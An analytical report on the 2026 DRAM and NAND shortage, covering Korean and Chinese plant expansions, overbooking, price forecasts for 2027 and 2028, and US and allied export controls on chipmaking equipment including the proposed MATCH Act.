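SK hynix has decided to spend 54.3 trillion won (about $40 billion) on two more plants in South Korea, according to Kwon. About 35 trillion won will go to Y2, its second plant in Yongin, and 19 trillion to M17 in Cheongju. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Chen reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Time is a bigger problem, because SK hynix aims to open the first cleanroom at M17 only at the end of 2028. If it then needs six months to install equipment and nine to twelve months to ramp up production, M17's first lines will reach full output in the spring or summer of 2030.

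Samsung is adding lines for HBM and server DRAM at its large existing site in Pyeongtaek, which is quicker than building on empty land. The Yongin complex that includes SK hynix's plants is now due to be complete in 2033 instead of 2045, and the Yongin complex planned for Samsung in 2039 instead of 2047. Samsung's plans for Pyeongtaek and Yongin total 2,030 trillion won (about $1.5 trillion), but it would spend that over many years, so the total doesn't show how much supply to expect in 2027 or 2028.

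CXMT's best chance to gain market share is therefore in 2027 and 2028, when its new plants should be increasing output and much of the Korean expansion will still be under construction. Its lead on any single plant is a year or two at most. The Korean companies can also use that time to add machines at existing sites, which have workers, power and water.

Some of the Korean dates also look optimistic. The government wants the first plant of a new chip cluster in the southwest, on the site of a military airport in Gwangju, to reach its first stage of completion in 2029. But it does not expect to move the airport's operations until mid-2028, which leaves at most 18 months to build on the cleared land. South Korea's chip industry association has urged the government to speed up the power and water supply.

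## Whether Chinese output will ease the shortage and lower prices

CXMT's new Shanghai plants are unlikely to reach full output before 2028, but phone and PC makers could get relief much sooner, according to Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. On SMIC's earnings call on February 11, 2026, he said that AI demand was squeezing the supply of memory for phones and PCs, but that frightened buyers were making the shortage look worse than it was and that it might begin to ease in the third quarter.

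### Did Zhao call it a crisis?

Some headlines turned his remarks into a warning. Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026) reported that SMIC had said the industry was entering "crisis mode".

Zhao was speaking Chinese, and the English translations differ. In a machine-made transcript, *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026), he says that "a sense of crisis" had amplified demand and that "everyone is somewhat panicked and anxious". In Nikkei Asia's translation, which Zuhair quotes in *Even China's Largest Chip Company, SMIC, Isn't Safe From DRAM Shortages*, the industry is in an "urgent crisis mode to race to secure memory". Zhao probably did use the word "crisis", but he was describing buyers' mood, and his point was that this mood exaggerated the shortage.

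Zhao compared memory buyers to a traveler who urgently needs a flight. If Air China has no seats, the traveler tries China Eastern and then China Southern, so three airlines see demand for a seat that one person will use. He had been through five earlier memory cycles, and Thairath Online reports that he saw double booking in every severe shortage.

### How overbooking inflates demand

Suppose a phone maker needs 100 chips and doubts that any supplier will deliver in full. It orders 100 from each of three suppliers, so together they see demand for 300. When one delivers, the phone maker cancels the other 200. Orders have fallen by two-thirds, although the company is making as many phones as it planned.

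Even a little overbooking can distort the market. Suppose buyers need 100 units and the industry can supply 95, a shortfall of 5%. If customers who account for a fifth of demand triple their orders, total orders rise to 140 and suppliers can fill only 68% of them. Other customers see their orders going unfilled and have a reason to overbook too.

Hoarding, by contrast, takes real chips off the market. Zhao said distributors were holding large stocks while they negotiated prices. He expected them to sell once new capacity opened and prices peaked, so their stocks would reach the market at the same time as the new plants' output.

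Nobody knows how much of the demand in 2026 came from overbooking. Goldman Sachs put the year's shortfall at 4.9% for DRAM and 4.2% for NAND, the largest since 2011, according to *存储芯片短缺持续 国内产业链深度受益* (Zheng, 2026). In May, the Counterpoint analyst MS Hwang told the South China Morning Post that stockpiling had not yet led to excess inventory. CRN Asia reported that he also pointed to the multi-year supply agreements that cloud providers and makers of AI processors were signing. A company that commits to several years of purchases is probably not double booking. Overbooking was therefore more likely among phone makers, PC makers and distributors than among the cloud companies whose orders were driving prices.

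### Why a contract chipmaker feels a memory shortage

A phone maker that cannot get memory does not need camera sensors, display drivers or charging chips either, and SMIC makes chips like these. In November 2025, Zhao said customers were reluctant to commit to orders for the next quarter because no one knew how many memory chips would arrive, according to TrendForce.

SMIC responded by moving capacity to power-management chips for data centers and cars, and by converting some microcontroller and logic-chip lines to memory. The share of its business from PCs and their accessories fell by four percentage points in the last quarter of 2025. The converted lines mainly made specialty memory, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Street Too Bearish on Smartphones* (2026), so they probably did little for companies that needed DDR5.

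Zhao also urged customers not to cut orders for other chips too far, because they might lose sales when memory supply recovered. SMIC had an interest in giving this advice, since those orders kept its plants busy.

### What happened to the third-quarter forecast

Zhao based his forecast on how quickly memory makers could get equipment. The highest-priority buyers, about a third of the total, would wait four or five months, most others seven or eight, and the slowest 12 to 16. He thought the new lines would not help with HBM for years, because stacking and testing limited HBM output and AI customers were slow to approve suppliers. The extra wafers would therefore go to phones and PCs, where approval is faster. He expected this to take nine months to a year, but added as a personal view that the market might turn as early as the third quarter.

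The shortage did not ease in the third quarter. The industry's DRAM revenue grew another 24.5% from the second quarter, to more than $192.6 billion, mainly because contract prices rose, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). In August, IDC expected the PC market to shrink by more than 11% in 2026 and supply to get worse toward the end of the year. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had each cut their shipment targets more than once, TechRadar reported.

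SMIC's second-quarter revenue still rose 36% from a year earlier to $3.0 billion, and its profit rose 262%. Zhao credited chips that support AI processors rather than a recovery in phones, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). SMIC planned to raise its prices in the third quarter. It was also considering more equipment for its existing plants, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

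Zhao's forecast seems to have failed because he thought of AI demand mainly as demand for HBM. Data centers also need ordinary server memory. TrendForce found that North American cloud providers ordered extra standard server modules after settling their multi-year agreements, and that these orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. A new production line that could not make HBM could still help fill these orders, so its output did not have to go to phones.

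Zhao's longer estimate of nine months to a year, which put the turn between November 2026 and February 2027, has held up better. In mid-November, sellers on the spot market, where traders sell chips for immediate delivery, were cutting prices to clear their stocks while buyers waited for further falls (Seo, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*). Zhao had expected hoarders to behave this way. But DRAM spot prices were falling mostly for older DDR4 chips, and large buyers get most of their memory through contracts, whose prices were still rising.

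### Contract prices from early 2026 to December

TrendForce publishes quarter-to-quarter changes in contract prices as ranges. The 2026 figures below come from Zheng and from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The 2027 DRAM figures come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the 2027 NAND figures come from Kwon's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026).

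| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | up 90–95% | up 55–60% |
| Second quarter of 2026 (forecast) | up 58–63% | up 70–75% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | up 10–15% | up 15–20% |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | up 5–10% | flat to down 5% |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | up 3–8% | falling |
| Third quarter of 2027 (forecast) | up 0–5% | falling |
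| Fourth quarter of 2027 (forecast) | up 0–5% | falling |

If the second-quarter forecast was right, DRAM cost about three times as much by the middle of 2026 as at the end of 2025. The industry's DRAM revenue grew 3.6-fold between the last quarter of 2025, when TrendForce put it at $53.6 billion, and the third quarter of 2026. Makers were shipping only slightly more memory than a year before, so nearly all of this growth came from higher prices. With the further rise forecast for the fourth quarter, DRAM would cost roughly four times as much as a year earlier.

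Another measure shows a smaller increase. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported on December 2 that the DRAM price had set a record for the tenth straight month and was more than double its level at the end of 2025. Nikkei probably follows a few widely traded chips, while TrendForce's range also covers server memory, for which cloud companies were bidding hardest.

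In November, the price of commodity DRAM for PCs rose for an eighth month, but more slowly because PC sales were weak. The price of the commodity NAND used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). Customers had switched to other kinds of NAND because this one was expensive and hard to get, so the fall doesn't clearly show that supply had become plentiful. Some Chinese companies were also putting off DRAM purchases because of the price.

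Prices are rising more slowly on average, but the increases differ between buyers. Nearly half of DRAM purchases come under long-term agreements that cap the price. If prices for that half rise 5% in a quarter when the average rises 12.5%, prices for the rest rise about 20%.

Buyers without agreements may also have been getting fewer chips. In October, industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). They probably meant the supply left for smaller customers rather than total output, since TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter.

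### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

TrendForce's quarterly ranges imply that DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. In its central scenario, contract prices first fall in the first quarter of 2028. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) explains that they could fall one quarter earlier if server builders cut their purchases sharply and companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks.

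In late November TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026. Buyers had become more cautious about 2027 and 2028. According to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), they worried that changes in US policy could slow data center construction and that Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies.

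Other forecasters also expect prices to rise more slowly. Counterpoint thinks they will stabilize around mid-2027. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly that year as DRAM capacity grows, and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Goldman Sachs, however, thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, though it is cautious about 2028 and has sharply cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK hynix.

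One Korean forecast may be close to TrendForce's, although it sounds far more bullish. An analyst cited in Edaily's *"반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점"* (2026) expects the average price of Samsung's and SK hynix's DRAM to be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026, but much of that increase has already happened. Even if contract prices stayed at their fourth-quarter 2026 level throughout 2027, that year's average would be 29% above the average for 2026. With the rises TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would be about 48% higher. Both figures assume that contract prices rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026 and by the middle of TrendForce's ranges in the other three quarters.

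The first fall in prices won't make memory cheap again. In December, TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* raised the possibility of a return to "pre-AI pricing", but cautioned against too much optimism. Prices would have to fall by about 75% to return to their late-2025 level, which would take more than three years at a rate of 10% per quarter.

Forecasts this far ahead also have a poor record. At the end of 2024, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to fall by 8 to 13% in the next quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*. By the last quarter of 2025, those prices were rising by 45 to 50%.

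### How much difference Chinese output could make

Morgan Stanley forecasts that CXMT's share of the world's DRAM bits will rise by about five percentage points between 2025 and 2028. If its rivals produce as much as they would have otherwise, those five points are extra supply, about equal to the entire DRAM shortfall that Goldman estimated for 2026. Counterpoint forecasts a gain of only two points for CXMT.

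Even two points could affect prices noticeably. An analyst on the SMIC call reminded Zhao of an earlier rule of thumb, apparently that a 5% supply gap could double prices. In 2026 a gap of about that size raised prices by much more. A small addition to supply could likewise lower prices a lot, though nobody can say by how much.

Most of CXMT's extra share would arrive in 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to fall anyway. In 2027, the expansion is more likely to slow the rise in prices than to reverse it.

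### Are Chinese chips cheaper?

Estimates from the first half of 2026 put Chinese memory prices from 5% to more than 15% below those of rivals. Arisa Liu, a researcher at a Taiwanese institute, estimated the largest discount, comparing chips with equivalent specifications. But the discount was shrinking, and Hwang thought Chinese makers were by then winning customers partly because they had chips to sell when their competitors did not.

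By August, at least some foreign buyers no longer got a lower price from CXMT than from Samsung, and they could not book CXMT's chips beyond the current quarter. With more orders than chips, CXMT had little reason to offer a discount. The price comparison also depends on the buyer's contract with Samsung. A company with a long-term agreement that caps prices may pay Samsung less than CXMT asks for a new order, while a company without one may pay both about the same. This could be why the senators who wrote to Apple found that CXMT sometimes charged more than its rivals.

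CXMT could afford to charge far less. At its third-quarter gross margin, a chip it sold for $100 cost about $10.50 to make, so it could halve the price and still have a gross margin of 79%. YMTC could also cut prices a long way. Neither has much reason to do so while its plants are full, but both would have reason to once they were running new lines and needed customers for the extra chips.

A foreign company would also struggle to buy many chips from CXMT at any price, because CXMT gives priority to Chinese customers. Even if Washington approves, CXMT's shortage of capacity could keep Apple from getting the chips it wants (Yang, 2026, *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*).

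### How chips sold in China can help buyers elsewhere

Foreign buyers can benefit from CXMT's expansion without buying its chips. Suppose Lenovo needs 100 units of DRAM and buys 60 from Samsung and 40 from CXMT. If CXMT opens a new plant and sells Lenovo 60, Lenovo needs only 40 from Samsung. Samsung can then sell the other 20 to HP, so HP gets more memory even though CXMT's chips all stay in China.

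CXMT's 20 units help other buyers only if they are new output. Apple's plan to use CXMT's chips in China would therefore not have helped other buyers while CXMT was sold out. Samsung also has to keep using the capacity it frees up for ordinary DRAM instead of converting it to HBM.

Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server DRAM for 2027. North American cloud companies quickly took most of the freed supply, so DRAM makers lost few sales and prices kept rising. The same could happen when Chinese chips replace Samsung's in Lenovo's laptops. Samsung would offer its spare capacity to the highest bidder, which in 2026 was usually a data center company rather than a laptop maker such as HP. Laptop makers will benefit fully from Chinese output only when cloud companies have enough memory.

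For NAND, by contrast, TrendForce now expects an oversupply in 2027. The same Chinese companies cut their orders for data center drives, partly because they could not get enough AI processors and already had stocks to use up. North American companies ordered more, but not enough to make up the difference.

### Plants that open into a glut

Memory makers order plants when prices are high and get the output two or three years later. Because they all see the same prices, their new plants tend to open together. If buyers needed 100 units in 2026 and the industry supplied 95, supply growth of 19% a year, the rate SEMI expects for memory capacity, would bring output to about 135 units in 2028. Demand would also reach about 135 if it grew 16% a year. Demand growth of 19% would keep the shortage at 5%, while growth of 10% would leave 11% more memory than buyers needed.

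Small errors in forecasting demand can therefore turn a shortage into a glut, and overbooking makes those errors more likely. If customers order 140 units but need only 100, a company that plans a plant around those orders will discover the excess only when customers cancel.

The shortage may ease first in NAND flash. TrendForce expects makers to spend $29.9 billion on NAND equipment and plants in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026, and to raise output by 25 to 30%. It expects total demand to fall, according to ITHome's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), partly because phone and PC makers will probably put less storage in each device to avoid raising their prices. Buyers of those devices may not gain much from cheaper flash, since a laptop sold at the same price with half the storage costs more per gigabyte.

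YMTC's third plant is due to start around the end of 2026, so its first significant output will probably arrive when NAND prices are falling. YMTC can afford a large drop in prices, and it plans to use part of the plant for DRAM, which should still be scarce in 2027. But customers have yet to approve its DRAM, and if they are slow to do so, YMTC will have to either leave machines idle or make more NAND.

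The DRAM plants face the same risk, but later. CXMT's Shanghai lines should approach full output in the year when TrendForce expects prices to start falling, and SK hynix's M17 would do so around 2030, after the downturn that Sigmaintell thinks possible. DRAM prices have fallen steeply before. In the decade to 2025, the lowest price per gigabyte was 77% below the highest. Another such fall would make memory cheap for device makers but would also threaten the new American plants.

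Long-term agreements might make the next slump milder. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) argues that they reduce large buyers' dependence on the spot market and could moderate the usual swings. There is a little evidence that they work, since the Chinese cloud companies cut only the server DRAM orders that were outside their agreements. But that cut was modest and came while prices were still rising, so it doesn't show whether buyers would keep to their agreements if they could get the same chips elsewhere for half the price.

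TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to generate about $1.3 trillion of free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. If they spend much of it on new plants and CXMT also expands as planned, memory could become very cheap around the end of the decade, but that would be too late to help PC makers that were short of chips in 2026 get through 2027.

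## Whether equipment controls can slow the new plants

CXMT and YMTC have the money and customers for their new plants, so a lack of machines is the most likely cause of delay. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls have held back Chinese memory technology, especially in DRAM, but by late 2026 they had done little to limit how many wafers the two companies could process. Congress may soon pass a ban that would go much further.

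### The machines a memory plant needs

Chipmakers mainly use three kinds of machine to build a chip. Lithography machines, or scanners, project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching machines remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and deposition machines add thin films of material. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

A few companies in three countries supply most of the advanced machines. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best of these, immersion scanners, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes most of them, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. The leading suppliers of etching and deposition machines are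 Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

DRAM depends more on fine lithography than NAND does. Its cells lie side by side across the wafer, so a company has to print finer lines to fit more of them. Engineers measure how fine the lines are by the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next. In the standard layout, a cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch. Reducing the half-pitch from 18 to 15 nanometers therefore shrinks the cell from 1,944 to 1,350 square nanometers and lets 44% more cells fit in the same space.

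NAND depends more on deep etching. Manufacturers add cells by stacking more layers, and the lines within each layer can stay fairly coarse. The hard part is etching narrow holes straight down through the whole stack. A company without the best etching machines can build the stack in sections and etch each one separately, but this adds steps, and the holes have to line up across sections.

### The US rules

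The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US export controls. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau announced that exporters would need a license to supply a plant in China that makes DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less, or NAND with 128 or more layers. The bureau would normally refuse a license if the plant's owner was Chinese, and decide case by case if the owner was a multinational such as Samsung.

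*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a license for any item within US jurisdiction, even a pump or spare part, if the exporter knows that it will help such a plant develop or make chips. American citizens and companies also need a license to ship or service foreign-made equipment for these plants, which matters because chipmaking machines need regular expert servicing.

In December 2022 the bureau put YMTC on the Entity List because, according to *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), YMTC might pass American goods on to Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, which were already listed. The listing covers supplies even for YMTC's older production lines, and the bureau normally refuses licenses. The same rule added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines.

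The last large expansion of US export controls came in December 2024. It added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, according to *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applied the foreign direct product rule to more types of equipment. It wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it had designed its controls to affect advanced chip production without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains. That is hard to do with DRAM because the memory in an ordinary new phone counts as advanced.

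### Why the rules cover CXMT

CXMT is not on the Entity List, but the rules on advanced plants apply to any plant in China that crosses the 18-nanometer threshold. For a time it was unclear which DRAM plants did, because "18-nanometer" is partly a trade name for a generation of DRAM chips whose real dimensions vary.

In December 2024 the bureau replaced its half-pitch test for advanced DRAM with physical measurements. DRAM would count as advanced if its cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, almost exactly the area the standard layout gives for a half-pitch of 18 nanometers. But the bureau then found that real 18-nanometer chips had larger cells, so the rule did not cover some plants it was meant to restrict.

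A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometers, equivalent to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometers. It also lowered the density at which a chip counts as advanced from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. The bureau acknowledged that the changes covered DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. It didn't name any, but CXMT is by far China's largest DRAM maker and was almost certainly the main target. CXMT's main process in 2026 is well past the new limit. Wang and colleagues rate it equal to the industry's "1z" generation, two steps beyond the 18-nanometer generation.

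The January rule also extended the controls on foreign-made equipment to any plant making advanced DRAM or logic chips, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. Equipment for CXMT's advanced plants therefore already needs a license, and putting CXMT on the list, as senators have urged since 2025, would add less than it seems to. It would cover supplies for any older lines and make it harder for exporters to claim ignorance.

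YMTC's move into DRAM could bring the company under more equipment controls. The January extension left out NAND plants, but YMTC's third plant is supposed to make DRAM as well as NAND.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

A US ban achieves little if a Chinese plant can buy an equivalent machine from an American ally. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. Since September 2023 it has also required a license for ASML's newer immersion scanners, and in September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models. Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses for 23 types of equipment, including some used for etching and deposition.

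Japan and the Netherlands mainly restrict particular machines, while the United States also restricts particular customers and plants. If a Tokyo Electron etching machine is not among the 23 types of equipment Japan controls, the company can sell it to CXMT for an advanced plant, even though Lam Research would need a license to supply a similar one. Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule to stop such sales, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the December 2024 version.

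US rules already cover re-exports of American technology, and the gap in the controls is mostly in machines that allied companies make themselves. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), which argues for new legislation, misleadingly describes the problem as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China.

A great deal of chipmaking equipment still reached China. China accounted for 42% of the world's spending on such equipment in 2024, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). The same article cites House members' claim that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned explainer, estimates that the three largest American toolmakers had about $19 billion of revenue from China at stake in 2025.

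These totals include equipment for every kind of chip, and much of it probably went to plants making older chips, which the rules allow. Chinese companies were probably also stockpiling before the rules tightened, which makes the totals a less reliable measure of normal demand. Some machines for plants opening in 2027 may therefore have been in China for years.

### How the controls hold CXMT back

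Without EUV, CXMT has to use immersion scanners, which cannot print lines with a half-pitch much below 40 nanometers in a single exposure. Its newest process has a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometers in part of the memory array, according to TechSpot's *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips* (2026).

CXMT uses a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning to make lines finer than its scanner can print. The scanner prints a coarse line, and a deposition machine coats its sides. An etching machine then removes the original line, leaving the two coatings as thinner lines. Repeating the process turns the two lines into four. The scanner therefore only has to print a half-pitch of about 48 nanometers, four times the final 11.95, which it can do easily.

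The technique makes up for a weaker scanner with extra etching and deposition, so each wafer takes longer and has more chances to pick up defects. It also produces only parallel lines, so the plant needs further exposures to cut them into separate pieces.

Micron made its own version of this generation without EUV, so CXMT's achievement is plausible. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have lower yields and more difficulty increasing production than it did with its previous process. They estimate that CXMT's DDR5 already costs over 30% more per bit to make than Samsung's, SK hynix's or Micron's, and suspect that both limited equipment and a lack of know-how contribute to the gap. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, but the know-how will probably improve even if the equipment doesn't.

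A 30% cost disadvantage hardly matters during a shortage. Suppose Micron can make a gigabyte of DRAM for $1 and CXMT can make it for $1.30. If the price is $10, their gross margins are 90% and 87%. If the price falls to $1.20, Micron still earns 20 cents per gigabyte, while CXMT loses 10 cents. The controls will therefore hurt CXMT's finances far more in the next slump than they did in 2026.

Later generations will also be harder to make without EUV. Micron made one more generation without it, then adopted it for the next, known as 1c, which Samsung and SK hynix also make with EUV. Citrini nevertheless forecasts that CXMT will process about 150,000 wafers a month on 1c in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. CXMT would have to make 1c in volume without EUV, which none of its rivals has tried.

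CXMT may instead change the shape of the cell. TechNode's *CXMT plans next-generation DDR5 server memory using denser DRAM architecture* (2026) reports that CXMT plans to launch server memory with upright transistors by the end of 2026, which would reduce the cell's area from six times the square of the half-pitch to four times. A chip could then hold 50% more cells without finer lines, a gain about as large as going from 18 to 15 nanometers. But this was only a plan in October, and even an on-time launch would not show that CXMT could make such chips cheaply in large numbers.

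Several analysts think equipment will limit CXMT's growth as well as its technology. The headline of Shilov's August article calls access to advanced tools a bottleneck for CXMT's future plans, and Citrini names lithography as one of the main near-term constraints. Morningstar attributes CXMT's technology gap partly to its restricted access to equipment.

Export controls are only one reason immersion scanners are scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML and Nikon cannot raise output quickly because each machine contains tens of thousands of parts. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are also competing for the scanners.

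### What the controls have not stopped

In February 2026, three anonymous sources told Nikkei Asia that YMTC had largely overcome the controls by finding ways to make memory with less advanced machines. They may have exaggerated, but YMTC's products support their account. Its 267-layer chips have more than twice as many layers as the threshold in the US controls. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that by August YMTC was also producing a more advanced mix of layer counts than SK hynix. This progress would be expected if the controls on lithography hurt DRAM more than NAND.

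CXMT has kept expanding too. Wang and colleagues expected it to add capacity for 85,000 wafers per month in 2026, compared with 60,000 for SK hynix, 30,000 for Micron and 15,000 for Samsung. Those figures slightly overstate CXMT's relative strength, because its rivals were short of cleanroom space. But over 2026 to 2028, they still expected CXMT to add 235,000 wafers per month, as many as Micron and more than either Korean company. If the controls were seriously limiting its capacity, CXMT could hardly expand as fast as companies that can buy any machine on the market.

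CXMT's new process is weaker evidence. The company announced in September 2026 that the process was in mass production, making two kinds of LPDDR5X memory for phones and laptops, and claimed that it could rival the most advanced processes in use. But "mass production" can describe a line with small volumes and poor yields, and CXMT could make the announcement without publishing either figure. The process does show that the controls have not kept CXMT's technology at the 2022 threshold.

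Chinese toolmakers have helped both companies. More than half of the equipment going into YMTC's third plant is reportedly Chinese, and most of it is probably for etching, deposition and cleaning. Liang and Li report that Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), one of China's largest toolmakers, had shipped more than 6,800 etching chambers by the end of 2025. Its deposition machines for filling tiny contact holes with tungsten had also passed production tests and won volume orders.

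The shortage gave Chinese suppliers an opening. A source at one supplier told Liang and Li that foreign companies such as Shin-Etsu Chemical and Entegris could not deliver quickly enough. Chinese suppliers sold few wafer carriers, the boxes that hold wafers between manufacturing steps, in 2025, but some customers expected to buy more than half of their carriers from them in 2026.

Lithography is the exception. As of August, neither SMEE nor its Chinese rival SiCarrier had delivered a commercial immersion scanner, according to Tom's Hardware, so the best scanners in YMTC's new plant are almost certainly foreign. Even a plant that can replace nine-tenths of its machines with Chinese ones still needs the remaining foreign machines to run.

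Citrini expects SMEE to start volume production around the end of 2026 and SiCarrier to have a production-ready scanner in 2028. It thinks lithography will no longer limit China's output of mature types of DRAM after that. Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese scanners will produce meaningful amounts of DRAM before the early 2030s. The later date is more believable, because the toolmakers still have to expand production and the memory makers have to learn to use unfamiliar machines. Washington could probably still slow CXMT for several years by withholding scanners.

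### The push for a countrywide ban

In February 2026, a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to keep the most important chipmaking machines and their parts out of all of China, and to block servicing "to the extent feasible", according to IBS Electronics. The group was led by John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

They mainly argued that rules aimed at particular companies are hard to enforce once a machine is in China. US officials need Chinese cooperation to inspect a plant, and arranging a visit can take weeks or months. In principle, a company could buy a scanner for an older line and later move it to an advanced one. Citrini also thinks that Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its technology with three other Chinese DRAM makers, so a measure that stopped only CXMT might shift production to them.

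The Commerce Department has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which treats the January 2025 correction as minor. In April, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026).

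The bill would ban exports to anywhere in China of immersion scanners and cryogenic etching machines, which are especially useful for NAND because they cool the wafer to cut deeper holes. It would also restrict sales and servicing for five named companies: CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong. *Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* summarizes these provisions. If allies did not adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, Washington would extend its own rules to their companies' products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

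### Toolmakers and allies

American toolmakers could lose part of their $19 billion of Chinese revenue, which helps pay for their research. Their Chinese customers would also have another reason to buy from AMEC. Pete Ricketts, the bill's Senate sponsor, argues that it would help American firms by ending the disadvantage they face because US restrictions are stricter than those of allies (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). He is partly right, because the bill would stop Tokyo Electron from taking orders that Lam Research has to refuse, but Lam would not get those orders either.

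CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, acknowledges that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. The 150-day deadline is meant to make countries act together, but it does so by threatening close allies, who might resent it enough to cooperate less on other controls. Washington could probably carry out the threat against ASML, whose scanners use American parts, but that would cause a serious dispute with the Dutch government.

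A countrywide ban could also hurt Samsung and SK hynix, which both make memory in China. The 2022 rule let the Commerce Department treat their plants differently from Chinese ones. Unless Congress allows similar treatment, a law aimed at CXMT could reduce the output of two companies that HP and Apple depend on. In July, Beijing called the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

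### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. In July the Senate planned to add it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

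On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and they expected to release the text within days (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 5, the equipment ban was close to becoming law.

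According to the unsigned explainer, the Senate version of the bill names five Chinese companies and the House version names 15, including toolmakers. The House list could make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get the foreign parts they need to build substitutes.

### What a ban would do to the new plants

A ban on new sales would mainly affect production lines that don't yet have their machines, because Chinese companies already own many immersion scanners and can keep using them. Mast exaggerated when he said, as his committee approved the bill, that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips".

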